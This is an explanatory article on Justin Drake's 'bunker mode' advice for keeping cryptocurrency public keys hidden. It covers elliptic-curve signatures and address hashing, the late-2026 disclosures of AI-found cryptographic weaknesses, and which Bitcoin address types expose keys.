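# Justin Drake's "bunker mode": protecting crypto funds by keeping public keys hidden

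## How an address can hold funds without showing its public key

Bunker mode means holding cryptocurrency only at addresses whose public keys nobody but the owner has seen. Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, named it in October 2026, when he warned that AI-assisted mathematics might break the signatures behind most wallets before quantum computers do. It requires no change to Bitcoin or Ethereum, because both already let an address receive money and keep it for years while the public record shows only a hash, or short fingerprint, of its public key.

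A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that thousands of computers, called nodes, each copy and check. The coins exist only as entries in that ledger, and an owner has a secret number, called a private key, that authorises changes to the entries. As Ethereum's documentation puts it in *Ethereum accounts*, "You never really hold cryptocurrency, you hold private keys." If the key gets out, the owner usually has nobody to appeal to. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google's quantum computing group co-authored by Drake, points out that a single forged signature is enough for an irreversible theft.

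### From private key to public key

The secret number is the private key, usually written *d*. Wallet software picks it at random from the whole numbers between 1 and roughly 2^256, so it can have up to 78 decimal digits. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 4. Keys, Addresses*, a person can also make a usable key without software by tossing a coin 256 times and writing down the results as binary digits.

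From *d* the wallet computes a public key, which other people use to check the owner's signatures. The computation takes place on an elliptic curve. Bitcoin and Ethereum accounts both use one called secp256k1, which consists of the points (x, y) that satisfy

y² = x³ + 7 (mod p)

where p is a fixed prime number slightly below 2^256, and "mod p" means keeping only the remainder after division by p. A simple rule combines any two points on the curve into a third point on the same curve, and mathematicians call this addition. The definition of secp256k1 also includes a starting point, G, that every user shares. The public key Q is G added to itself *d* times:

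Q = dG

Nobody could carry out 2^256 additions one by one, so the wallet doubles G repeatedly to get 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, then adds up the ones it needs. For instance, 13G is 8G + 4G + G. A full-sized private key takes about 500 steps at most, which a phone finishes in a fraction of a second.

Working backwards from the public key to *d* is much harder. On a toy version of the curve with p = 17 and G = (15, 13), the multiples 2G, 3G, 4G and 5G are (2, 10), (8, 3), (12, 1) and (6, 6). The points follow no visible order, and someone who sees only (6, 6) has to work out that *d* was 5. They can do this on the toy curve by listing fewer than twenty points, but on secp256k1 the list would have about 2^256 entries.

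Finding *d* from Q is the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem, called the "curve problem" here. Babbush and colleagues state that most cryptocurrency security rests on the assumption that this problem is hard. The assumption is unproven, and confidence in it comes from decades in which researchers looked for a fast method on ordinary computers and published none. Elliptic-curve keys suit blockchains, where every node has to process them, because they are almost ten times smaller than those of RSA, the older public-key system, at a similar level of security.

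### What a signature proves

If Eve broadcasts the instruction "send 5 ETH from Alice's account to Eve's account", the nodes need a way to detect that it did not come from Alice. Ethereum and most Bitcoin transactions use the elliptic curve digital signature algorithm (ECDSA) for this.

Alice's wallet first hashes her transaction down to a number z. It then picks a fresh secret random number k, computes the point R = kG, and takes r, the x-coordinate of R. The second half of the signature is s = (z + rd)/k, with the division done in the curve's own remainder arithmetic. Alice publishes r and s and keeps *d* and k to herself. Anyone who has her public key can then check that

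sR = zG + rQ

The two sides are equal because s times k equals z + rd, and multiplying both sides by G turns k into R and d into Q. Checking the signature doesn't require the private key that made it. If Eve changes the amount or the recipient after Alice has signed, z changes and the equation no longer holds.

A valid signature therefore proves that whoever made it knew *d*, the private key behind Q, and used it to sign this exact transaction. If a thief works out *d*, nodes can't tell the thief's signatures from Alice's.

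### From public key to address

People do not usually send money to a public key. They send it to an address, which in the common case is a hash of one. A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, always the same string for the same data, and its designers intend that nobody should be able to work back from the output to the input. Each blockchain has its own recipe:

- **Bitcoin:** RIPEMD-160(SHA-256(public key))
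- **Ethereum:** the last 20 bytes of Keccak-256(public key)

Bitcoin and Ethereum derive addresses from public keys using published hash functions. In Bitcoin, SHA-256 reduces the public key to 32 bytes and RIPEMD-160 reduces those to 20. Wallets then add a version number and a checksum that catches typing errors, and write the result as text. For Ethereum, the code in RareSkills' *generate ethereum address from private key python* joins the two 32-byte coordinates of the point Q, hashes them with Keccak-256 and keeps the last 20 bytes. Written in hexadecimal with "0x" in front, these bytes make the 42-character address.

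Both methods produce 20 bytes, or 160 bits. Some Bitcoin addresses are made by hashing a spending condition instead of a key, and others contain an unhashed public key, which matters to anyone sorting through old holdings.

### Receiving shows the hash, spending shows the key

To pay Bob, Alice needs only his address. On Bitcoin, her transaction creates an entry that can be spent by anyone who provides a public key with the specified hash and a signature that matches the key. On Ethereum, her transaction increases the balance recorded under Bob's address. Bob signs nothing in either case, so the ledger holds his money and 160 bits of the hash of his public key, while the key itself stays in his wallet.

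Bob reveals his public key when he spends the funds. In Bitcoin's common hashed address types, his transaction must include both his signature and the complete public key. Every node hashes the key, compares the result with the hash recorded in Alice's payment, and then checks the signature against the key. *Bitcoin and quantum computing* (2017) pointed out that an attacker who can derive private keys from public ones has no key to work from until the coins move.

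Ethereum transactions leave the public key out, and a reader might take that for better protection. It is not. Every term in the signature equation is public except Q, so anyone can rearrange it:

Q = (sR − zG)/r

Two points on the curve share the x-coordinate r, and the transaction includes an extra bit that identifies which one is R. Nodes run this calculation on every ordinary transaction because they identify the paying account by hashing the recovered key. A single signature from an Ethereum account therefore exposes its public key.

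In both systems the exposure is permanent, because a blockchain keeps its history and thousands of copies exist. Gershteyn and Alber (2026) stress in *Quantum Horizon*, a study of the quantum threat to both currencies, that once funds have been spent from a Bitcoin address, anyone can read the public key for any balance left there or sent there later.

### Two layers, in numbers

Cryptographers measure the strength of a system in bits. In *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, Cook (2026) explains that a system with x bits of security takes as much computation to break as AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, with an x-bit key. Each additional bit doubles the work. The best published general methods for solving the curve problem take roughly as many operations as the square root of the number of possible keys. For secp256k1, that is the square root of 2^256, or 2^128. This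 128-bit security is the only protection an exposed key has. Cook estimates that a brute-force attack at that level would take enough energy to boil all the water on earth.

The figure of 2^128 is based only on what is publicly known, and that limit has become important. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name the systems or the methods.

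For an unused address, an outsider has only the 160-bit hash. The straightforward attack is to guess private keys and compute the address for each until one matches. With 2^160 possible addresses, a match takes about 2^160 guesses.

The two numbers, 2^128 and 2^160, are about 3.4 × 10^38 and 1.5 × 10^48. Gershteyn and Alber put the Bitcoin mining network at about 860 quintillion hashes per second in June 2026, the output of some 4.3 million specialised machines. If the whole network could work on the curve problem, and each operation took no more computation than one of those hashes, 2^128 operations would take about 12.5 billion years. At the same rate, 2^160 guesses would take 54 billion billion years. Both figures understate the time an attacker would need, because curve arithmetic takes more computation than a mining hash and mining chips cannot do it.

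Attacking a hidden key takes 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) times as long as attacking an exposed one. While both layers are sound, this makes no practical difference, because even the faster attack would take 12.5 billion years. Hiding the key helps when one of the layers fails.

| What still holds | Work to rob an exposed key | Work to rob a hidden key |
|---|---|---|
| Curve problem and hash function | about 2^128 operations | about 2^160 guesses |
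| Hash function only | little or none | about 2^160 guesses |
| Curve problem only | about 2^128 operations | about 2^128 operations |
| Neither | little or none | little or none |

Bunker mode relies on the hash that hides the public key. News accounts tend to describe two barriers in sequence. In *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* (Wise, 2026), the attacker reverses the hash and then goes after the private key. That is a fair picture of what a clever attacker would have to do, but the work for the two steps adds rather than multiplies, so the total of 2^160 plus 2^128 is still 2^160 for any practical purpose. Someone who guesses private keys at random never has to solve the curve problem. A hidden key is therefore about as strong as its hash, and the curve still protects it if the hash is broken.

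### Why the curve might fail and the hash might not

Hiding the public key would not be worth the trouble if both layers were likely to be broken at the same time. They might not be, because they work very differently.

Points on an elliptic curve can be added together, and if one private key is the sum of two others, its public key is the sum of their public keys. Signatures depend on this structure, because the checking equation above balances only if relations between secret numbers carry over to the corresponding public points. But mathematicians can also study the structure, and a new theorem about it could in principle make the curve problem easier.

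A hash function has to run forwards and give the same output each time for the same input, but its outputs don't have to add together in any meaningful way. Its designers can therefore cut up the input, shift the pieces around and mix them through dozens of rounds, until changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. The hashes of two numbers should give no hint of the hash of their sum. This leaves much less mathematical structure to prove theorems about, and an advance in the theory of curves would have no obvious bearing on SHA-256 or Keccak-256.

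Quantum computing offers a worked case of one layer failing without the other. A large enough quantum computer would solve the curve problem efficiently, Gershteyn and Alber explain, whereas against Bitcoin's address hash it would only reduce 160 bits to about 80. Eighty bits sounds thin, and they do call it the narrowest margin among the hashes they looked at; the mining network already performs about 2^79 hashes for every block. What saves the hash is that each quantum step would be enormously more expensive than a mining hash, and that adding machines speeds up the search very little. (They credit Keccak-256 with a wider margin, but that is for its full 256-bit output, and an Ethereum address keeps only 160 bits of it.)

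Hash functions are designed to have little structure, but such designs have failed before. Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, made this objection to Drake, writing, "Historically hash functions have been more broken than elliptic curves" (Torpey, 2026, *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*). He is right about the record, but the best-known failures, in the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, were collisions, in which researchers learned to construct two inputs with the same hash. Stealing from an unused address requires finding an input that matches an existing hash, which is harder. No practical way to do this is publicly known for SHA-256, RIPEMD-160 or Keccak-256. Bitcoin addresses have slightly more protection than Ethereum's because an attacker working backwards would have to get through two different hash functions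 instead of one.

The view that the hash is the safer layer is a reasonable judgement about structure, but it is unproven. If it is wrong, the curve still protects the owner of an unused address, who is no worse off than everyone else.

### An old piece of advice

Holding coins behind fresh keys is nearly as old as Bitcoin. Satoshi Nakamoto, the currency's pseudonymous inventor, wrote in the 2008 white paper that "a new key pair should be used for each transaction", a passage included in the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *The Quotable Satoshi*. Nakamoto recommended this for privacy, as an additional firewall to keep transactions from being linked to a common owner. If someone uses one address for everything, anyone who learns whose it is can see the owner's whole transaction history. Nakamoto conceded that some linking would remain, because a transaction that draws on several earlier payments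 shows that they all had the same owner.

Protection against a broken signature scheme was a by-product of the advice to use a new key pair for each transaction, and it applied only to hashed addresses. Some early Bitcoin payments went directly to a public key, so a new key pair helped privacy but did not hide the key. With a hashed address, an owner who follows the advice strictly signs once with each key and sends any remaining funds to the next one, which is very close to what Drake now recommends. *Bitcoin and quantum computing* predicted in 2017 that most Bitcoin wallets would automatically generate a new key after each transaction once quantum computers became commonplace. Ethereum users, by contrast, tend to keep the same account and sign with it repeatedly.

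## What Drake proposed in October 2026 and what has been disclosed since

Drake published his proposal on X on 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers produced by one of its internal models. *Can Quantum Computers Break Bitcoin?* (Daodu, 2026) quotes his reaction: "mathematical superintelligence is upon us." Drake feared that such a model could find a new way to compute private keys from public keys on ordinary computers. ECDSA might then fail before quantum computers were ready. He thought that in the worst case this could happen in "months, not years".

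Until then, Drake had mostly warned about quantum computers. His new warning concerns a classical break, meaning one that runs on ordinary computers, which would come with less notice. Outsiders can follow the progress of companies trying to build a quantum computer. The hardware for a classical break already exists, so the danger would begin as soon as someone had the right idea, and that person might tell nobody.

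Drake was extrapolating from what AI could do in mathematics generally. Nobody had published comparable progress on the curve problem itself, and most of the argument that followed was about how far AI's general mathematical ability was evidence that it could make such progress.

### What he asked holders to do

Drake asked the industry to "calmly begin planning for 'bunker mode'" and told holders not to panic or rush. Some coverage made this sound more urgent than it was. Wise describes a call for an immediate mass migration, under a headline that begins with "Initiate".

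The plan starts with the largest holders. Exchanges and custodians, the companies that keep coins for customers, often hold a great deal of money behind a single key. If an attack were possible but expensive, those keys would be the ones worth attacking. Large custodians also need longer than anyone else to prepare, since moving their reserves involves several people and a lot of checking.

Each holder would move most of their funds to new addresses that had never signed a transaction, then leave the funds there. Drake compared this to deep cold storage, in which the owner keeps keys offline and uses them only in an emergency.

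When an owner spends from an address, the signature exposes its public key, so Drake instructed owners to sweep the remaining funds into another unused address, ideally in the same block. A block is a batch of transactions that the nodes add to the ledger together, about every ten minutes on Bitcoin and every twelve seconds on Ethereum. If the payment and the sweep enter the ledger in one block, no money is left at the exposed address by the time the block is final.

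Drake's plan has no end date. "Exiting bunker mode safely will require post-AI cryptography," he wrote, meaning signatures based on mathematics that AI has not weakened. Bitcoin does not yet support such signatures, so people who follow his advice have to wait for an upgrade that developers have not finished.

He also expected Satoshi Nakamoto's coins to give smaller holders some protection. The coins are famous, have not moved in over fifteen years, and in many cases sit behind exposed keys. Drake reasoned that a thief would start with them, and that everyone else would see them move and know that the curve had failed. This assumes the thief goes for the easiest large target. A more patient thief might start with wallets that nobody watches, to avoid being noticed.

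It is less certain which custodians Drake named. Wise lists Binance, Robinhood, Bitbank, and Bitfinex with Tether. Only Binance has independent support, because Drake publicly told that exchange to move funds in December. The other names come only from Wise's article, which says there are four companies but lists five.

### How likely people thought it was

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin replied the same day. He agreed that people should take the risk from AI-accelerated mathematics seriously and depend less on cryptography that it might weaken. But he added, "I don't recommend anyone scramble to move their funds to new wallets today." Moving funds carries its own risks, and Buterin didn't think the threat was close enough to justify them. His position was similar to Drake's, since Drake had also asked for planning.

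Several people who work in wallet security thought Drake had little evidence. Yehuda Lindell of Coinbase and Lucien Bourdon of the hardware wallet maker Trezor both pointed out that no published result weakens the curves. Lindell also doubted that hash functions were the safer layer. Michael Gutkin, vice president of research at the security firm Fireblocks, said Drake was describing a classical break, not a quantum one. He said that nobody had demonstrated such an attack and that experts disagreed about how likely one was.

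Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, feared that AI could leave the world without public-key cryptography, the family of methods in which one key is public and its partner is secret. That would affect more than wallets, because secure websites, software updates and private messages also depend on these methods.

Lindell and Bourdon were right about the published record in October, and Drake had no attack to show. For decades, the people best able to break elliptic curves were mostly academics, who build careers on publishing what they find, so a long period without a published advance was decent evidence that nobody had made one. It is weaker evidence when companies run unreleased models on the same problems and decide afterwards what to make public. Drake's critics had no way of knowing what those companies had found.

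### The warnings of 2 December

By late November many people suspected that the labs were holding something back. On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells", and predicted that some of the new algorithms would break systems in use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, thinks much of the early panic came from people misreading this post. Five days later Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, which uses different mathematics from Bitcoin and Ethereum signatures. These results briefly looked like the bombshell.

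On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which sets the cryptographic rules for the government's most sensitive systems, told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces the announcement, in which the NSA said that AI companies had privately disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use".

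The NSA did not describe the discoveries, but it published a list of steps to take in response, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Prince*. It tells operators to first inventory all the cryptography they use, then flag every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, two large curves that the US government standardised. They should also flag the EdDSA signature scheme, some older key-exchange systems, and all pairing-based cryptography, which uses elliptic curves with an extra mathematical operation. The NSA still recommends P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for the keys at the root of a system's security, and it tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in old equipment.

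secp256k1 is an elliptic curve other than P-384 and P-521, so it falls within the category that the NSA wants operators to flag. So does almost every other curve in use. Ethereum is affected twice over, because the computers that agree on its new blocks sign with BLS, a pairing-based scheme. But the advisory concerns government systems and their suppliers, and as Constantin points out, the NSA never stated in it that anyone had broken an algorithm.

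On the same day, the NSA issued a calmer joint statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile this with the NSA's own notice, which had referred to "a significant threat".

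The two documents conflict less than they seem to. The NSA's notice attributes the significant threat to the new discoveries combined with the older concern about quantum computers, and the three bodies ruled out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. Both documents are therefore consistent with a danger that is some time away or that affects only a few systems. That is limited comfort to the owner of a very large wallet with an exposed key, who might be one of the few people worth attacking.

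Part of the NSA's urgency also has little to do with wallets. The agency warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, and nobody can take back a secret that a rival has copied. But a coin owner can move coins away from an exposed key at any time before the key can be broken, and once the coins have moved, the old key is worthless.

The NSA had briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which told the *Financial Times* that the discovery concerned algorithms in current use and was separate from the lattice work. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*. He too saw no immediate threat. His remark means that a second government has vouched for the result itself, whereas the American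 agencies had said only that companies had disclosed one.

Late that evening, eight companies backed the American call: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, was much blunter on X. "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal," he wrote. He told engineers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Prince knows more than the public does, but his advice is hard to reconcile with the NSA's, since the agency still accepts RSA and the P-384 elliptic curve for now. He may have meant that all of it should eventually be replaced, not that all of it is already weak.

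### What the two labs confirmed

On Saturday 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the government had been referring to their findings. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lie "in the underlying mathematics" and have always existed. A flaw in the mathematics affects every correct implementation and can be fixed only by replacing the method, whereas most security flaws are mistakes in a particular piece of software that its developer can correct with an update.

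The companies also said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards chosen by NIST, the US standards agency. They have restricted access to the results and will not publish their methods or the exact dates. They are adding safeguards meant to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Both companies' plans show more concern than the phrase "no immediate threat" might suggest. They had expected to take several years to replace their vulnerable cryptography, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. Companies don't usually speed up such a large job for a remote possibility. They also gave the reason that "American labs are not the only research labs," which is unrelated to their own conduct.

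The White House circulated the statement, along with one from the Director of National Intelligence. An American official told Axios that bank accounts were not being drained and that people did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Officials coordinated the messages to avoid another week like the previous one, when even security experts had struggled to tell how serious the warnings were.

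*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reports that neither the labs nor the government have identified the affected standards or said whether the discovery breaks them outright or only weakens an assumption behind them. The difference matters to wallet owners because a weakened curve may still protect their funds. For example, a curve that goes from 128 bits of security to 120 is 256 times easier to break, but still no one can break it.

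The lack of information led to rumours. Some people online feared that banks and large parts of the internet would be open to attack within days or weeks. On 4 December the investor Martin Shkreli announced, as a hoax, that someone had proved P = BQP. This would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve everything quantum computers can, including the curve problem. OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it publicly.

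### Which curves, and who says so

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptographic libraries of the programming language Go, tried to work backwards from the NSA's list on the evening it appeared. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought", and gave as examples P-256 and Curve25519, which protect a large share of web traffic. He thought P-384 and RSA might do as a stopgap.

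Valsorda also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers. A quantum algorithm would be no great threat without a large quantum computer to run it, and the NSA had mentioned no progress in building one. His reasoning is sound, but the NSA has not confirmed any of it. Part of the list also has a more ordinary explanation, because the agency has preferred P-384 to 256-bit curves in its own rules for about a decade. Valsorda's argument is strongest where it relies on the urgency the agency expressed on 2 December, which was new.

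The next day, 3 December, Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, announced that they would move away from P-256. Google said that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting keys on that curve from certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. It gave "increased urgency" as its reason and mentioned no attack. Google had signed the joint industry statement the night before, so the timing gives some support to Valsorda's reading. It does not prove that reading, because P-256 will have to be replaced eventually anyway.

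On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation issued the clearest warning about a named curve. It wrote that BN254, a pairing-friendly curve used in privacy tools such as Tornado Cash and in many systems that compress proofs about transactions, "should now be treated as insecure, including against classical, non-quantum attackers". It added that ether and tokens in ordinary wallets were not affected and that their owners did not need to do anything.

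On 7 December the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the weakness found by the two labs involves elliptic curves (summarised in Stone 2026, *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness*). Some sources said that the attack was more than theoretical and needed no quantum computer, which agrees with Valsorda. One said that it seemed to affect only a weaker version of the standard. The newspaper could not find out which curves were affected or how badly.

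The *Times* also reported that Anthropic found the weakness in October and that OpenAI largely replicated it in November, dates the companies had withheld. "Replicated" fits a little awkwardly with the companies' own word, "separately", though a lab can reach the same result independently a month later. If October is right, Anthropic found an unpublished weakness in elliptic curves in the same month that Drake posted his warning, while his critics were correctly saying that no published result existed. That timing would not show that Drake knew anything or that his own curve is affected, but it would show that the published record could settle little about whether such weaknesses existed.

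No official source has named secp256k1. Stone reports that, as of 8 December, no lab or government agency had said it was affected, and nobody had shown an attack on it. The table below separates the official statements from the other claims.

| Source | Cryptography identified | Bearing on secp256k1 |
|---|---|---|
| NSA advisory, 2 December | Every elliptic curve except P-384 and P-521, among other systems | Covered by the category but not named |
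| NSA, CISA and White House cyber office, 2 December | Some cryptography in current use | None stated |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre | Algorithms in current use, unrelated to the lattice papers | None stated |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | Some of the cryptography that protects the internet | None stated |
| Google, 3 December | P-256, with no attack named | None stated |
| Ethereum Foundation, 6 December | BN254 | Ordinary wallets unaffected |
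| *New York Times*, 7 December, from unnamed sources | Elliptic curves, perhaps only a weaker version | Unknown |
| Valsorda's inference | 256-bit curves, with P-256 and Curve25519 as examples | Implied by its size |
| Drake's estimate | secp256k1, BN254 and BLS12-381 | Weakened, by an amount he guesses at |

The Ethereum Foundation's warning comes closest to answering the question, because every ordinary Ethereum wallet depends on secp256k1. If the foundation believed the curve had failed, it could hardly have told those users to do nothing. But it is not a government agency and did not claim to have seen the labs' results. Its advice also covers only what users need to do now, not whether the curve has been partly weakened.

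CoinDesk, as quoted by Tsai, reported that four wallets inactive since Bitcoin's first year each moved 50 bitcoin to newer types of address hours after the NSA's announcement. Nobody has explained the transfers, so only their timing links them to the announcement.

### Drake's estimates of cost and timing

Drake returned to the subject in the first days of December, putting the curves' present security at roughly 128 bits, in line with published estimates. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Justin Drake Says AI Could Weaken Cryptography Within Months* (2026) reports what he said would happen if that figure fell. At 100 bits, an attack would still be beyond any state. At 80 bits, a state might manage it, and at about 60 bits, a large cluster of graphics processors, the chips used for AI, would be enough.

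A day later, Drake asserted that AI had found a better classical attack on elliptic curves and that secp256k1 "can no longer be considered unconditionally safe". He guessed that its security might have dropped to about 85 bits, and that BN254 and BLS12-381, the curve used for Ethereum's BLS signatures, might be less secure still. These figures come from Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), an AI-written summary of a report by the crypto news site Unchained. Drake called them "speculative best guesses" and acknowledged that nobody had disclosed how long the attack takes to run.

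Each additional bit doubles the work, so the steps on Drake's scale are much larger than they look. The last column of this table shows how long each level would last against a machine performing 860 quintillion curve operations per second, which is the number of hashes the Bitcoin mining network computes each second.

| Security | Drake's assessment | Time at 860 quintillion operations per second |
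|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | Today's accepted level | 12.5 billion years |
| 100 bits | Beyond any state | 47 years |
| 85 bits | His guess for secp256k1 after the new attack | 12.5 hours |
| 80 bits | Perhaps within a state's reach | 23 minutes |
| 60 bits | Within reach of a large GPU cluster | About a thousandth of a second |

No such machine exists, and real times would be much longer at every level, so the column is useful only for comparing rows.

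A fall from 128 bits to 85 would cut the work needed for an attack by a factor of almost nine trillion, but on Drake's scale wallets would still be out of reach of ordinary criminals. An attack at 85 bits takes 32 times as much work as one at 80, the level at which he thinks a state might succeed, and about 34 million times as much as one at 60. Only the very largest wallets would be worth that effort, and Drake's advice also put the largest holders first. He told Binance to empty two Bitcoin addresses with exposed keys "ASAP" and gave other custodians eight to twelve weeks, while smaller holders did not need to act yet.

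The cryptographer Jonas Nick called the evidence that 256-bit curves are broken "very thin". That seems fair for the figure of 85 bits, because Drake has published nothing that would let anyone check it. His scale from 128 down to 60 is more useful because it does not depend on that guess, and readers can apply it to whatever number the labs or the government eventually release.

Drake's timing estimate depends on who has access to the strongest models. He put unreleased frontier systems about nine months ahead of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. If a leading lab found and reported an attack, blockchains might therefore have about nine months to move before the method spread widely. He also thought a lab could prove that a break was possible while keeping the method secret. The labs' 5 December publication falls well short of such a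 proof because it omits both the curve and the cost.

Nine months from October 2026, when Anthropic reportedly made its discovery, is July 2027. That is just after the two labs plan to finish their own migration and within the period of greatest risk that Drake named at the end of November. At that time, he expected attacks using ordinary computers to become possible in 2027 or 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* (2026).

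The nine months are a rough estimate. The actual time could be shorter if a lab elsewhere already has a comparable model or someone steals the result, and longer if open models reach the same general ability but nobody uses them on this problem, or if they don't find the same idea. Ethereum's developers are aiming for mid-2028 for the upgrades that would replace its vulnerable signatures. By Drake's dates, the attack could be widely available for roughly a year before the replacement is ready, and bunker mode is meant to cover that year.

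## Which Bitcoin addresses show their public keys

An owner planning for bunker mode has to find out which of their coins already have exposed public keys. Whether a Bitcoin address exposes its key depends on the address type and whether anyone has spent from it. Some types show the public key as soon as a payment arrives, so a new address of one of those types gives no protection.

### Coins, outputs and scripts

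Bitcoin's ledger is a list of transactions, each of which uses up earlier payments and creates new ones. A payment that nobody has used up is an unspent transaction output, or UTXO. The ledger has no accounts and records no balances, so a wallet calculates its balance by searching the ledger for UTXOs that its keys can spend and adding up the amounts.

Each output contains an amount and a locking script, a short piece of code that sets the condition for spending that amount. To meet the condition, the spender supplies an unlocking script, which nearly always includes a signature. An address is an abbreviated locking script. The sender's wallet gets the script type from the address's first characters and the hash or key that goes inside the script from the rest.

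According to Babbush and colleagues, seven standard types of script lock the overwhelming majority of bitcoin. All seven depend on elliptic-curve signatures, so none would protect a coin from a thief who could read its public key and compute the private key from it. They differ in when the public key becomes readable.

### The seven types

Pay-to-public-key (P2PK) is the oldest type. Its locking script contains the recipient's whole public key, so the recipient only has to add a signature to spend the coins. Miners received most of their rewards this way in 2009 and 2010. P2PK has no address format, but some block explorers (websites that display the ledger) show these coins under an address starting with 1, which can mislead someone checking very old holdings.

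Bare multisig (P2MS) is for coins that several people control together. The script lists n public keys and requires signatures from any m of them, for example two out of a company's three directors. All n keys are visible from the start. A thief would need m private keys, but breaking two keys takes only twice the work of breaking one, which adds a single bit of security.

Pay-to-public-key-hash (P2PKH), whose addresses start with 1, soon replaced P2PK. The output contains only the 20-byte hash of the key, and the owner reveals the key when spending. Pay-to-script-hash (P2SH), whose addresses start with 3, hides a whole script in the same way. The script may contain a multisig arrangement, a time limit or more elaborate conditions, and the owner publishes it, with any keys in it, when spending.

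P2SH also allows scripts that require no signature, such as those that held bounties in 2013 for anyone who found weaknesses in certain hash functions. These scripts aren't a safe way to avoid revealing a public key, because an unlocking script without a signature isn't tied to a particular recipient. Once someone broadcasts the answer, anyone can copy it into their own transaction and try to take the money first.

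In 2017, the Segregated Witness (SegWit) upgrade added a successor to each of the two hashed types. P2WPKH hides a key, P2WSH hides a script, and addresses of both types start with bc1q. P2WPKH addresses have 42 characters, and P2WSH addresses have 62 because they contain a longer hash. P2WPKH is now the most popular address type. Some wallets wrap a SegWit script inside a P2SH address, so an address starting with 3 may belong to an ordinary single-key wallet. Wrapping doesn't change when the public key appears.

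The newest address type in wide use is pay-to-Taproot (P2TR), which Bitcoin adopted in 2021. Its addresses start with bc1p and contain an unhashed public key, so the key is exposed as soon as the address receives its first bitcoin. By contrast, the owner of a new bc1q address can receive payments for years while the key stays hidden.

| Type | Address starts with | On the ledger when coins arrive | Added when the owner spends | Key hidden until first spend? |
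|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2PK | No address | The public key | A signature | No |
| P2MS (bare multisig) | No address | All n public keys | m signatures | No |
| P2PKH | 1 | 20-byte hash of the key | The key and a signature | Yes |
| P2SH | 3 | 20-byte hash of a script | The script, any keys in it, and signatures | Yes |
| P2WPKH | bc1q (42 characters) | 20-byte hash of the key | The key and a signature | Yes |
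| P2WSH | bc1q (62 characters) | 32-byte hash of a script | The script, any keys in it, and signatures | Yes |
| P2TR (Taproot) | bc1p | A 32-byte public key | A signature, or one script and what it requires | No |

### Why Taproot shows the key

It seems odd that Bitcoin's developers, having hidden public keys for a decade, should have put them back in plain view. They were trying to make complicated spending conditions cheaper and more private. A Taproot output combines an ordinary public key P, called the internal key, with a fingerprint m of a list of alternative conditions:

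Q = P + hash(P, m)G

The output contains only the x-coordinate of Q. The owner can spend the coins in two ways. On the key path, the owner signs with the private key for Q, which is the private key for P plus the number hash(P, m). On the script path, the owner reveals P and one of the alternative conditions, and satisfies that condition. When everyone involved agrees, they use the key path, and outsiders never learn whether there were other conditions.

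Q is still an ordinary point on secp256k1, and nodes accept any signature that matches it. A thief who could solve the curve problem for Q would therefore not need to know P or the conditions. This holds even if the owner has deliberately chosen an internal key that nobody can sign with, because Q still has a private key that the thief could compute. Coins that rely on the script path are no safer than other Taproot coins, since the rules allow a key-path spend from every Taproot output. *Quantum Disruption* (2025), a survey of quantum threats to blockchains, rates script-path coins as less exposed because their scripts stay behind a hash, but that hash protects only the keys inside the scripts.

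*Taproot* (Wuille, Nick and Towns, 2020), the proposal that specified the new type, explains why its designers decided against hashing the key. The first reason is that hashing would waste space. The designers wanted nodes to be able to check many signatures in one batch, and for this a node must be given each public key instead of recovering it from the signature, as Ethereum's nodes do. If the output held only a hash, the owner would have to add the 32-byte key when spending. A 20-byte hash would make the output smaller, but it is too weak for outputs that several people set up together, and a hash of adequate strength is about as long as the key.

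They also called hashing's protection against quantum computers or a break of the curve "very weak at best", because a transaction shows the key while it waits for confirmation and a very large part of the currency had exposed keys anyway. They thought real resistance would require different cryptography, which was outside the scope of the proposal.

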